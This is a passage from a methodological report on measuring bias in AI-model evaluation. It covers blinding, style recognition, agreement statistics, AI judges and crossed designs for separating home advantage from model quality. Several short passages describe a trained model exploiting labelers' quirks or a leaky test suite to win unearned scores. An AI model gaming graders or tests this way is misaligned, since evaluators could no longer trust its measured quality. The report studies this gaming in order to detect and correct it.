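The passages were the same throughout, so the labels caused the shifts. The human label also named Queneau, whose fame may have contributed to the shifts, but AI models reacted about as strongly when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The researchers did not test those simpler labels on people.

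Other experiments have found weaker effects or none. In *Know Your Author* (2026), short stories received an average rating of 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, and chance could explain the differences. But the experiment had about 250 readers, so it could easily have missed a half-point penalty. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which an AI label lowered trust in human-written text and a 2024 experiment in which a label had no significant effect.

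The effect seems to vary with the task, so a 13.7-point swing is not a safe estimate for other evaluations. These experiments also compared AI with human authors. Graders who compare two AI models may react less to a name, or may favor the model they believe is newer.

### Recognition by style

A model's style can reveal which model wrote an answer even when its name is hidden. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on answers from five chatbots. It identified the source of new answers 97.1 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. It also distinguished a Qwen model's outputs before and after instruction training with 96.8 percent accuracy, which is close to the comparison an evaluator makes between a trained model and its starting point. Similar models were harder to tell apart, with 59.8 percent accuracy among four sizes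 of the same Qwen model, against 25 percent for guessing.

Matching length and format did little to hide which model wrote an answer. With four other models, accuracy in identifying the source fell from 96.3 to 93.0 percent when the researchers asked for one short paragraph, and to 91.4 percent when they asked for plain text. It stayed above 90 percent even after another AI model rephrased the answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a simple classifier that used only word frequencies picked out a given model 92 to 96 percent of the time on English prompts, where guessing would give 50 percent. When it used only answer length in words, it was right 67 to 78 percent of the time.

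These classifiers learned from many labeled examples, which graders don't normally have, but the best AI judges no longer need them. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a single text and asked which model had written it, without listing candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98 percent or more of the texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. They cited habits such as Claude's spaces around dashes and GPT's missing commas before "and" in lists. But they rarely named the exact version, and Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Removing names does not hide the company from a strong AI judge, but it may hide which of a company's recent models is newer.

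People vary much more. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, four people who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 57 percent of the AI articles as AI-written, and about 52 percent of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. Five people who often used AI for writing flagged 93 percent of the AI articles and about 4 percent of the human ones. Recognising AI text is probably easier than telling two AI models apart, so these figures may overstate how often graders recognise a particular model.

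Labelers who have read thousands of a model's outputs may recognise that model more easily than newcomers. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and the nearest evidence is mixed. One of the five frequent users, who had no experience with Claude, flagged only 80 percent of its articles after flagging 97 percent of GPT-4o's, but three others without experience of Claude flagged at least 97 percent of its articles.

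Graders may not learn to recognize AI outputs from exposure alone, without feedback. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one a person had written. Those who were told the answer after each pair were right 65.1 percent of the time and improved with practice. The others were right 55.4 percent of the time and did not improve. However, each person saw only 17 scored pairs, far fewer than a labeler sees in months of work. Telling labelers which outputs come from the newest model gives them similar feedback, so developers have a reason to withhold that information during training as well as evaluation.

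### Measuring whether blinding held

An evaluator can check the blinding by asking graders, after they have scored an output, which model they think wrote it. Medical researchers summarise such guesses with an index. Bang's index, from 2004, treats each trial arm separately:

Bang's index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

The index runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right, and 0 is ideal. Suppose graders give 100 answers about the trained model's outputs, of which 60 are right, 20 are wrong and 20 are "don't know". The index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40. If the answers are independent, the 95 percent interval is about 0.24 to 0.56. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives 0.2 as the strict cutoff for good blinding and 0.3 as a looser one, but describes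 both as ad hoc. By either cutoff, the blinding failed for these outputs.

The James index, from 1996, combines both arms. With its usual weights it simplifies to

James index = d + (1 − d) × w / (2e)

where d is the share of "don't know" answers, w is the share of definite guesses that are wrong, and e is the share that would be wrong if guesses had nothing to do with the true source. It runs from 0, when every guess is right, to 1, when everyone answers "don't know" or everyone guesses wrong. Researchers usually accept values above 0.5.

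Bang's index of 0.40 for the trained model can mean very different things, depending on what graders guess about the baseline. In the table, graders also give 100 answers about the baseline's outputs, again with 20 "don't know" answers. The last column shows the index from *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024). This index splits the "don't know" answers evenly, then takes the share of the trained model's outputs that graders attribute to the trained model and subtracts the share of the baseline's outputs that they attribute to the trained model.

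| Baseline outputs attributed to the trained model | Bang, trained | Bang, baseline | James | Petroff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Graders can tell the models apart in the first row but not at all in the last, where they attribute 60 outputs from each model to the trained one. This happened in an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, where all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, but 19 of the 21 who had sham acupuncture also thought theirs was real.

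The James index has the opposite weakness, because "don't know" answers can hide a leak. If 85 of 100 people in each arm answer "don't know" and the other 15 all guess correctly, the index is 0.85, which suggests that blinding worked. The share of "don't know" answers also depends on how staff ask the question. Petroff and colleagues report that the share was 29 percent at one site of a heart trial and 72 percent at another. They recommend making everyone guess, although people who dislike guessing may then leave the question blank.

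At least two medical evaluations of AI have measured how well their blinding worked. A study by He and colleagues compared initial heart measurements by an AI with those by sonographers, who normally make them. To hide the source, the researchers had the AI annotate just one heartbeat, although it could annotate every one, and matched its mix of measurement types to the sonographers'. The cardiologists grading the measurements identified the source correctly in 32 percent of cases, wrongly in 24 percent, and were unsure in 43 percent. Bang's index was below 0.1 for both groups. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists were right in 27 percent of cases and wrong in 25 percent, and both indices were even closer to zero. An outline on a heart scan leaves much less room for style than a page of text, so graders of chatbots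 will probably identify the source more often.

### When a correct guess is not a leak

A grader may guess correctly because the trained model's answers are better. In the example, 60 of the 80 definite guesses about the trained model were right, or 75 percent. If the trained model's output is better in 75 percent of the pairs graders compare, and they always assume the better output is the trained model's, they will be right 75 percent of the time even if they recognise nothing about its style. Monaghan and colleagues explain that CONSORT, the main reporting standard for medical trials, stopped recommending tests of blinding in 2010 partly for this reason, since patients' guesses at the end of a trial may only be hunches about whether the treatment worked.

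People seem to infer the source of a work from its quality. Among the participants whom Milička and colleagues gave no feedback, the odds of a correct guess were almost eight times as high when the person had found the human text easier to read, apparently because they took readability as a sign of a human author. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people tended to credit the pictures they liked to human artists, whatever the real source, although it is unclear from the data whether liking came before the guess. More detailed prompts to the AI made LinkedIn posts seem better but also made the AI's involvement easier to detect, so removing every clue to the source could also remove part of the improvement.

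Petroff and colleagues suggest asking patients to guess their treatment before they can feel its effects. Graders of text can't guess that early, because they see an output's style and quality at the same time. An evaluator can instead look at pairs of equally correct outputs, such as two programs that pass every test. If graders still identify the trained model in these pairs, correctness can't be the reason, though clearer code might be.

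Researchers can also check whether the result depends on what graders believed about the source. He et al. measured how much cardiologists changed the initial figure. On average, they changed the AI's figures less than the sonographers', by 0.2 points when they thought the source was an AI, 0.6 points when they thought it was a sonographer and 1.7 points when they were unsure. The AI's lead therefore probably didn't come from the cardiologists' beliefs about the source. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the cardiologists guessed the source after seeing the measurements.

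The label experiments give a rough estimate of how much a leak could affect the win rate. If graders reacted to their own guesses as strongly as people reacted to the labels in the Queneau experiment, an index of 0.40 for both models would shift the win rate by about 3 points (0.40 × 13.7 / 2), enough to change the result of a close comparison.

### What blinding leaves in place

Hiding the source of an output does not remove a grader's preference for the output itself. Ansari and colleagues had eight AI models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. On 200 of the questions, this advantage was 1.24 positions when the models' names were hidden and 1.15 when they were shown.

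The judges' bias towards their own answers more likely arises because a model writes the kind of answer it also rates highly than because it recognises its own style. Judges may have recognised their style when the names were hidden, but if that were the main cause, showing the names should have increased the bias, and it slightly reduced it. The researchers had not finished collecting doctors' ratings, so these figures show that the judges disagree but not which is right.

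Human labelers can have the same problem with a model that learned from their choices. The earlier breakdown divided a score into quality, common bias, pool-specific bias and noise. Knowing the source of an output would add a fifth part. Blinding can remove that part, but not the common or pool-specific bias.

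## What rater-agreement statistics can and cannot show

Evaluators often report agreement among their graders as a sign that the grades are sound. Agreement well above chance rules out pure guessing but not a shared bias. What else it shows depends on the statistic and on which raters the evaluator compares.

### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Raters who guess will sometimes match, so other measures subtract the agreement that chance would produce. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews the main ones. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960 and compares two raters, is

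κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave the same number of yes and no verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the whole dataset. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with rating scales. On a five-point scale, an evaluator can square the differences between ratings, so that a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. With two raters giving yes-or-no verdicts, alpha is almost the same as kappa.

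Gwet's AC1, from 2001, has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance:

AC1 = (P_o − P_c) / (1 − P_c)

For yes-or-no verdicts, P_c = 2π(1 − π), where π is the two raters' average share of yes verdicts. P_c is largest when the verdicts split evenly between yes and no, and approaches zero when nearly all are the same.

### When 90 percent agreement gives a kappa below zero

Suppose two raters check 100 answers for safety. Both say yes, the answer is safe, on 90 of them. They disagree on the other 10, with each rater alone in saying yes on five. Percent agreement is 90. Each rater said yes 95 times, so

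P_e = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

P_c = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It arises because yes verdicts are so common that the raters would agree 90.5 percent of the time by chance, which leaves little room for agreement above that level. The table compares this case with two others.

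| Verdicts on 100 answers | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes on 90, split 5 and 5 on the rest | 90 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Both yes on 45, both no on 45, split 5 and 5 on the rest | 90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Each rater says yes to 95 answers picked at random | 90.5 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The low kappa is informative here, although researchers often treat it as a defect. The two raters never said no to the same answer, so their verdicts give no evidence that they can recognise an unsafe one. AC1 does not reflect this, and is 0.90 even for raters who have not read the answers.

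Kappa's own weakness is that it changes with the mix of items. If both raters had called unsafe five of the answers they both called safe, agreement would still be 90 percent, but kappa would be 0.44. AC1 would barely move, from 0.89 to 0.88. Kappa or alpha is therefore suited to testing whether raters can tell the items in a batch apart. AC1 is suited to comparing consistency between batches with different mixes, as long as other evidence shows that the raters paid attention. Percent agreement is enough to predict how often a second rater would repeat a verdict.

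In side-by-side comparisons, kappa also depends on how the evaluator codes a choice. Suppose two graders both prefer the new model on 90 of 100 prompts and disagree on the other 10, with each preferring the old model on 5. Coded as "new" or "old", their choices have a kappa of −0.05. Coded as "left" or "right", with the answers in random order, the same choices have a kappa of about 0.80, because chance agreement drops to 50 percent. The left-or-right kappa measures agreement on which of two answers is better, while the new-or-old kappa measures agreement on which prompts the old model wins. With left-or-right coding, the 73 percent agreement among InstructGPT's training labelers would give a kappa of about 0.46.

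On a widely used scale from 1977, 0.46 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Journals often expect at least 0.60. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, consider such fixed cutoffs too rigid. They note that agreement in tests of users' preferences is typically only 0.3 to 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.60 would rule out most preference data, however carefully collected.

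### Consistent raters can be wrong

None of these statistics uses the right answers. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can raise agreement. Where a yes-or-no question has a right answer, a short formula shows why. If each rater is wrong on a share a of items, and the two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, then

percent agreement = 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ)

Two raters who are each wrong 16 percent of the time, with independent errors, would agree 73 percent of the time. So would two raters who are each wrong 30 percent of the time, if their errors correlate at 0.36.

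Suppose a developer with raters of the second kind screens them for agreement and briefs them together, and agreement rises to 84 percent. The error rate may have halved, from 30 to 15 percent, or it may still be 30 percent while the correlation has risen to 0.62, because the raters learned the same mistake from the briefing. The developer could tell which happened only by testing the raters on a sample of items with known answers. OpenAI screened its summarisation and InstructGPT labelers partly for agreement with its own researchers, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be for people hired at random.

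An evaluator can also check whether each rater scores equivalent prompts consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* did this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In 16.7 percent of cases, a rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a score of 100 to one version of a request about sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the other.

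Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts, but it isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. The more consistent half of the raters scored harm 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so filtering for consistency also selects stricter raters. (The paper's abstract gives the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but the results section reports them as the gap between these two groups.) Some of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale itself, since a rater who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to vary. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

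Self-consistency checks also miss a rater who consistently misreads a criterion, such as by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative". If a developer applies the same filter to labelers and graders, the two groups become more alike, which increases grader overlap.

### The effective number of raters

Correlated errors also make a panel of raters smaller than it looks. If n raters have equally variable errors and every pair of errors correlates at ρ, the error of their average varies as much as it would with

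n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. Ten raters whose errors correlate at 0.4 count as 10 / 4.6, or about 2.2. A hundred such raters count as 2.46, and no number of them can count as more than 1/ρ, which is 2.5.

In the earlier best-of-16 example, common bias, pool-specific bias and noise had variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raters from the same pool share both biases, so their errors correlate at 0.8, and ten of them are equivalent to 1.2 independent raters. Ten raters from ten different pools share only the common bias, so their errors correlate at 0.5, and they are equivalent to 1.8 independent raters. Even a very diverse panel therefore gains little when the common bias is this large.

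Researchers have measured ρ mostly for AI judges, using datasets with reference answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested judges on whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges pick the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check AI-written labels for online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
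|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Shop-label panel, several model families | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Even unanimous verdicts are weaker evidence than they appear. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and some of the items are ambiguous.

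Mixing model families does not always reduce shared errors by much. *SynthAVE* found that errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But Kohli found a gap of only about 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated about as strongly among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was much lower, at 0.07.

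Ignoring the correlation between judges' votes can make a difference between two models look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 answer pairs and tested whether their ten small judges significantly preferred the reference answers to the rejected ones. On one category of questions, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant preference in 79 percent of the draws, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52 percent. The gap was nearly as wide on factual questions but almost absent in mathematics. The reference answers were supposed to be better, so the extra findings were not false alarms. But the test that treats votes as independent would too often find a significant difference between two equally good models.

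A panel with a higher effective number of judges is not always more accurate. The three leading models in the table had an effective number of 1.4, and their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time. An eleven-judge panel that mixed leading and small models had an effective number of 3.8 and was right 91.5 percent of the time. The average correlation can also fall while majority votes become less accurate, if a small group of judges starts to share an error that the others don't make.

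The only estimate for people is rough. Kohli drew ten human labels per item and obtained an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels, about twice the figure for the AI judges. But the labels came from the same 100 people whose majority defined the right answer, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct. This biases the comparison in favor of people, so it doesn't show that human panels are more independent.

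### Agreement between two pools

Agreement within one pool cannot reveal a taste that the whole pool shares, but agreement between pools can. Wong and colleagues proposed a statistic for this, cross-kappa:

κ_x = 1 − D_o(X, Y) / D_e(X, Y)

D_o(X, Y) is the average disagreement between a rating from pool X and a rating from pool Y of the same item. D_e(X, Y) is the average disagreement between a rating from X and a rating from Y, regardless of which items they are for. Ratings from the same pool are never compared with each other.

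A low cross-kappa may mean that the pools have different standards, or only that the raters in each are noisy. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues divide by the agreement within the pools:

normalised κ_x = κ_x / √(κ_X × κ_Y)

Suppose cross-kappa is 0.30 and agreement within the two pools is 0.50 and 0.45. If the pools differed only through noise, cross-kappa would be about √(0.50 × 0.45), or 0.47. The normalised value is 0.30 / 0.47, or 0.63. Noise therefore explains part of the low figure, and a difference in standards explains the rest.

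The researchers tried this on about four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labeled the same videos using the same platform and form. In the table, the middle columns give agreement within each city, and the last two give cross-kappa, with the normalised value in brackets.

| Label | Mexico City | Budapest | Kuala Lumpur | Mexico City and Budapest | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur |
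|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.60 (0.96) |
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.47 (0.91) | 0.49 (0.85) |
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.27 (0.85) | −0.03 (−0.06) |
| Awe | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.08 (0.69) | 0.04 (0.21) |
| Contemplation | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.07 (0.90) | 0.04 (0.19) |

Raters in Mexico City agreed with raters in Budapest about sadness almost as much as they agreed with one another. Raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed well among themselves about contentment, but not at all with those in Mexico City. Kuala Lumpur's raters had the highest internal agreement on all five labels, so anyone choosing a pool by that measure would have picked them, even though raters in the other two cities did not share their idea of contentment. This difference doesn't mean Kuala Lumpur's raters were wrong, but measuring only their internal agreement would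 not have revealed it.

The normalised values become unreliable when agreement within the pools is low. The 0.90 for contemplation comes from dividing 0.07 by 0.08, and a small change in either number would change the result substantially. The paper gives no confidence intervals for cross-kappa and lists them as future work.

When two pools of graders score the same model outputs by the same method, their agreement can be normalised by dividing the correlation between raters from different pools by the correlation between raters from the same pool. A low value would be evidence of pool-specific standards, but finding out whether those standards favor the trained model takes a separate estimate of home advantage. A high value does not rule out bias common to both pools. In the best-of-16 example, quality has a variance of 1.0 and the whole score has a variance of 2.0. Scores from two raters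 in the same pool share quality, common bias and pool-specific bias, so they correlate at 1.8 / 2.0, or 0.90. Scores from raters in different pools share only quality and common bias, so they correlate at 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75. The normalised value is therefore 0.75 / 0.90, or 0.83.

If quality and common bias swapped variances, so that common bias had twice the variance of quality, all three numbers would stay the same. If pool-specific bias disappeared, the normalised value would be a perfect 1.0 even though every score still contained the common bias.

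### When experts disagree

Low agreement can be as hard to interpret as high agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight criteria without knowing which model had written it.

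The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the criteria, and psychologists usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The raters disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on attention-deficit disorder, where mistakes are less dangerous.

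Agreement was lowest on whether the AI had made its limits clear, with an alpha of −0.20. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. When a colleague gave a response a 4, this psychiatrist gave it a 2 in 96 percent of cases. According to interviews, they differed because the stricter rater wanted the AI to state outright that it was not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if it suggested seeing one. Both positions are defensible, and averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3 that reflects neither.

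Jafari and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies rather than error. The interviews support this for disagreement about the AI's limits, though three people are too few to show how common such differences are. A consistent difference in strictness is also enough to make alpha negative, but it does less harm than one might expect from a negative alpha, because a rater who gives nearly everything a 2 has almost no influence on which model scores higher.

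When raters disagree about whether it is acceptable for a response to suggest seeing a professional, a developer does harm by resolving the disagreement through hiring. If it keeps only the raters who accept such responses, agreement will rise, but the stricter standard will disappear from both the training labels and the grades.

### Testing whether an AI can replace a human rater

Agreement statistics also help developers decide whether an AI judge can stand in for a person. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a procedure that works even when different people rated different items. It needs at least three human ratings per item and repeats these steps several hundred times:

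1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and pick three human ratings for each.
2. Replace one of the three ratings, chosen at random, with the AI's.
3. Compute alpha for the all-human ratings and for the mixed ratings.
4. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha, then add a margin of 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).

The AI passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95 percent of the repetitions. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed alpha must reliably exceed 0.56.

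With step-by-step reasoning prompts, AI models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model used its best kind of prompt, the number rose to 95. About 100 items were often enough. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed when assigning star ratings to restaurant reviews, but none did when rating how persuasive an argument was.

One image dataset had an answer key, so the test could be checked against accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works on a task where people are right 94 percent of the time, but weaker evidence that it works on preference data, where people agree much less. In simulations, an AI that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1.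 Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2, as it was in most of their preference datasets.

A model can also pass with a mixed pool of raters but fit some of them poorly. On a dataset of safety ratings, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. Only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups, and the other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters.

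Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test's main weakness is that it cannot detect errors the AI shares with the human raters. They simulated a case where people and AI, when wrong, tended to choose the same wrong label. An AI that made more errors than the people passed only 2 percent of the time, despite sharing their bias. But the simulation varied how often the AI erred, and a developer could not have learned from the result that the bias existed. An AI that made fewer errors than the people passed 100 percent of the time when it shared their bias and 91 percent when it did not.

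This matters most for a judge trained on human labels. If the same pool of raters also supplies the test ratings, the judge will agree with them partly because it learned their habits in training.

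## Designs for independent evaluation

Agreement statistics describe graders after the grading is done. To learn how much of a gain depends on who graded, an evaluator has to plan ahead and change the graders, their instructions, the information they have, or the measure itself. These changes differ considerably in cost and in which part of the inflation they remove.

### From new graders to an outside body

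| Design | Bias it removes | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out labelers from the same source | Slips and personal tastes of the training labelers | Hiring a second team | Shared screening and instructions pass on the same taste |
| A pool with different recruitment and minimal instructions | Bias from one vendor's selection and briefing | A second vendor, and more ratings to offset noise | Graders use unknown criteria and still miss what most people miss |
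| Experts with more time or information | Errors due to haste or ignorance | Hundreds of expert hours | Experts share conventions, and may not be available again |
| Outcomes that need no opinion | Bias in graders' judgment | Building tests or waiting for results | The test accepts faulty work or covers only part of quality |
| Graders chosen and paid by an outside body | The developer's influence over grading and publication | Money, access and loss of control | The body hires from the training vendor or depends on the developer |

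In the best-of-16 example, where the true gain was 1.25 points, drawing graders from a separate pool instead of the labelers' own lowered the measured gain from 2.25 to 1.87. With expert graders, the measured gain would be between 1.87 and 1.25, depending on how much of the common bias they avoid.

Held-out labelers are cheap because the developer can reuse its vendor, interface and guidelines. But new labelers who follow the same process may reproduce the same quirks, which Ziegler and colleagues warned a model has an incentive to exploit.

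Minimal instructions avoid this, but then the evaluator doesn't know what graders reward, as happened with WebGPT. An evaluator can instead give half of a new pool of graders the original instructions and the other half minimal ones. The gap between the two halves measures the effect of the instructions, and the gap between the old pool and the half with the original instructions measures the effect of recruitment.

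A separate pool of people can also supply the standard for grading instead of the grades themselves. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained Llama models on PRISM ratings. Some models learned from all the raters, and others from a panel of 145 drawn by lot to match US adults on seven traits, such as age and religion. The researchers evaluated the models against 75 principles that an earlier project had collected from a representative US panel. The models trained on the 145-person panel ranked first under all six methods of combining the rankings. The personal tastes of PRISM raters cannot easily explain this result, since the principles came from other people. But both panels were meant to resemble the US public, so a bias common in that public would still improve these models' rankings.

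Expert grading takes a lot of time even when the question is narrow. For *OSReward* (2026), three graduate students independently judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer, writing down their reasons for each recorded attempt, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. The work took about 800 hours. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business executives' decisions, notes that another group of experts would give different scores, so anyone who wants to add a newer model has to bring back the original experts or repeat the study. Experts are most useful if they contribute nothing before the final score, as in sandwiching.

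Automated tests can be wrong too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied faulty programs that had passed an inadequate set of tests. Two AI judges rated faulty programs from strong models as more suspicious than sound ones only 59 to 64 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The same judges reached 79 and 89 percent on faulty programs from a much smaller model, although the tasks were different. An AI judge is therefore a weak safeguard against a bad test suite, and checking a random sample of passing programs by hand would be safer.

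An outside body addresses a separate problem, the developer's control over the evaluation. A developer that runs its own evaluation can pick the tasks, stop when the result looks good, or publish only the best of several versions, as some companies could on Chatbot Arena. To prevent this, the outside body has to choose the graders, keep the test items private, agree its fee before seeing the results, and have the right to publish the results. These measures don't change the graders' tastes, so the pool-specific bias comes back if the body hires graders from the vendor that supplied the training labels.

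### Two pools, two models

A lower score from new graders does not prove a home advantage, because the new graders may simply be stricter. The crossed design separates the two explanations. Pools A and B each train a model, using the same starting model, method and number of labels. Graders from each pool then compare both models with a single baseline. In this invented example, the figures are win rates in percent:

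| | Graders from A | Graders from B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained by A | 70 | 62 | 66 |
| Model trained by B | 60 | 68 | 64 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Home advantage is the average amount by which graders favor the model their own pool trained:

[(70 − 60) + (68 − 62)] / 2 = 8 points

The A graders' 10-point preference for the A-trained model would be a misleading estimate by itself, because that model is 2 points more popular overall. This adds 2 points to the A graders' preference and takes 2 points off the B graders' preference for the B-trained model, so averaging the two preferences cancels the effect.

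An evaluator could instead compare one model's scores from the two pools. The difference is 8 for either model (70 − 62 and 68 − 60), but the two differences match only because the graders in both pools happen to be equally generous. If the B graders gave both models 5 points more, the differences would be 3 and 13, though their average would still be 8.

Ecologists use the same design to test whether plants or animals have adapted to their home habitat. They move populations between habitats and measure how well each one does. Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues (2013), in *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation*, show that comparing one population at home and away mixes the effect of adaptation with that of habitat quality, while comparing locals with newcomers in one habitat mixes it with differences in the populations' general fitness. Averaging over all populations removes both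 of these other effects.

The mistake can be large in practice. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge one another's answers, with no model judging its own. They first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. Qwen looked strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi looked unbiased (−0.4), but this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the answers. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points, and the other two families had 3.4 and 8.4.

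Awuni and colleagues could estimate a bias for each family because every judge had the same number of wins to award, so none could be more generous than another. When trained models are compared with a separate baseline, a grader can favor both of them over the baseline or reject both, so only the average over the pools is reliable.

All graders should also score the same items. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited AI essay scoring for the halo effect, where a good impression of one trait raises the scores for others. Four of twelve AI judges seemed more prone to it than trained human raters who had scored different essays. But when the AI judges scored the same essays as two human raters, none showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human.

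### Why common bias cancels out

Let w_ij be the win rate of the model trained by pool i when pool j does the grading. Then

w_ij = m + t_i + g_j, plus h if i = j

where m is the overall level, t_i is the model's general appeal, g_j is the graders' generosity and h is the home advantage. Substituting this into the estimate gives

½[(w_AA − w_BA) + (w_BB − w_AB)] = ½[(t_A − t_B + h) + (t_B − t_A + h)] = h

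Both pools reward a shared bias equally, so the bias becomes part of t_i, along with true quality, and cancels out of the home advantage. Suppose the A-trained model learned to restate every question, and this habit raised its win rate by 10 points in both pools. Without the habit, its win rates would have been 60 and 52, and the home advantage would still have been [(60 − 60) + (68 − 52)] / 2 = 8 points.

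So the estimate is right, but both pools still give the A-trained model 10 points it didn't earn, and nothing in the table shows this. Cross-kappa, which measures agreement between pools, can't detect it either. Part of the evaluation therefore also needs known answers.

Training only one model per pool also gives weak evidence, because two training runs on the same labels can produce models that behave differently, and one of them may happen to match the other pool's judgments. If the evaluator trains several models on each pool's labels, they can check whether the home advantage is larger than the variation between runs. This multiplies the compute needed for training, so the design is more practical with small models, but their home advantage may differ from that of large ones.

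### Treating items and graders as samples

The 8 points would have come out differently with other prompts or other graders. A mixed-effects model accounts for both by treating some quantities as fixed and others as random draws from a wider population. For the crossed design, it is

log odds of a win = m + tM + gG + hH + (u₀ + u₁M + u₂G + u₃H) + (v₀ + v₁M)

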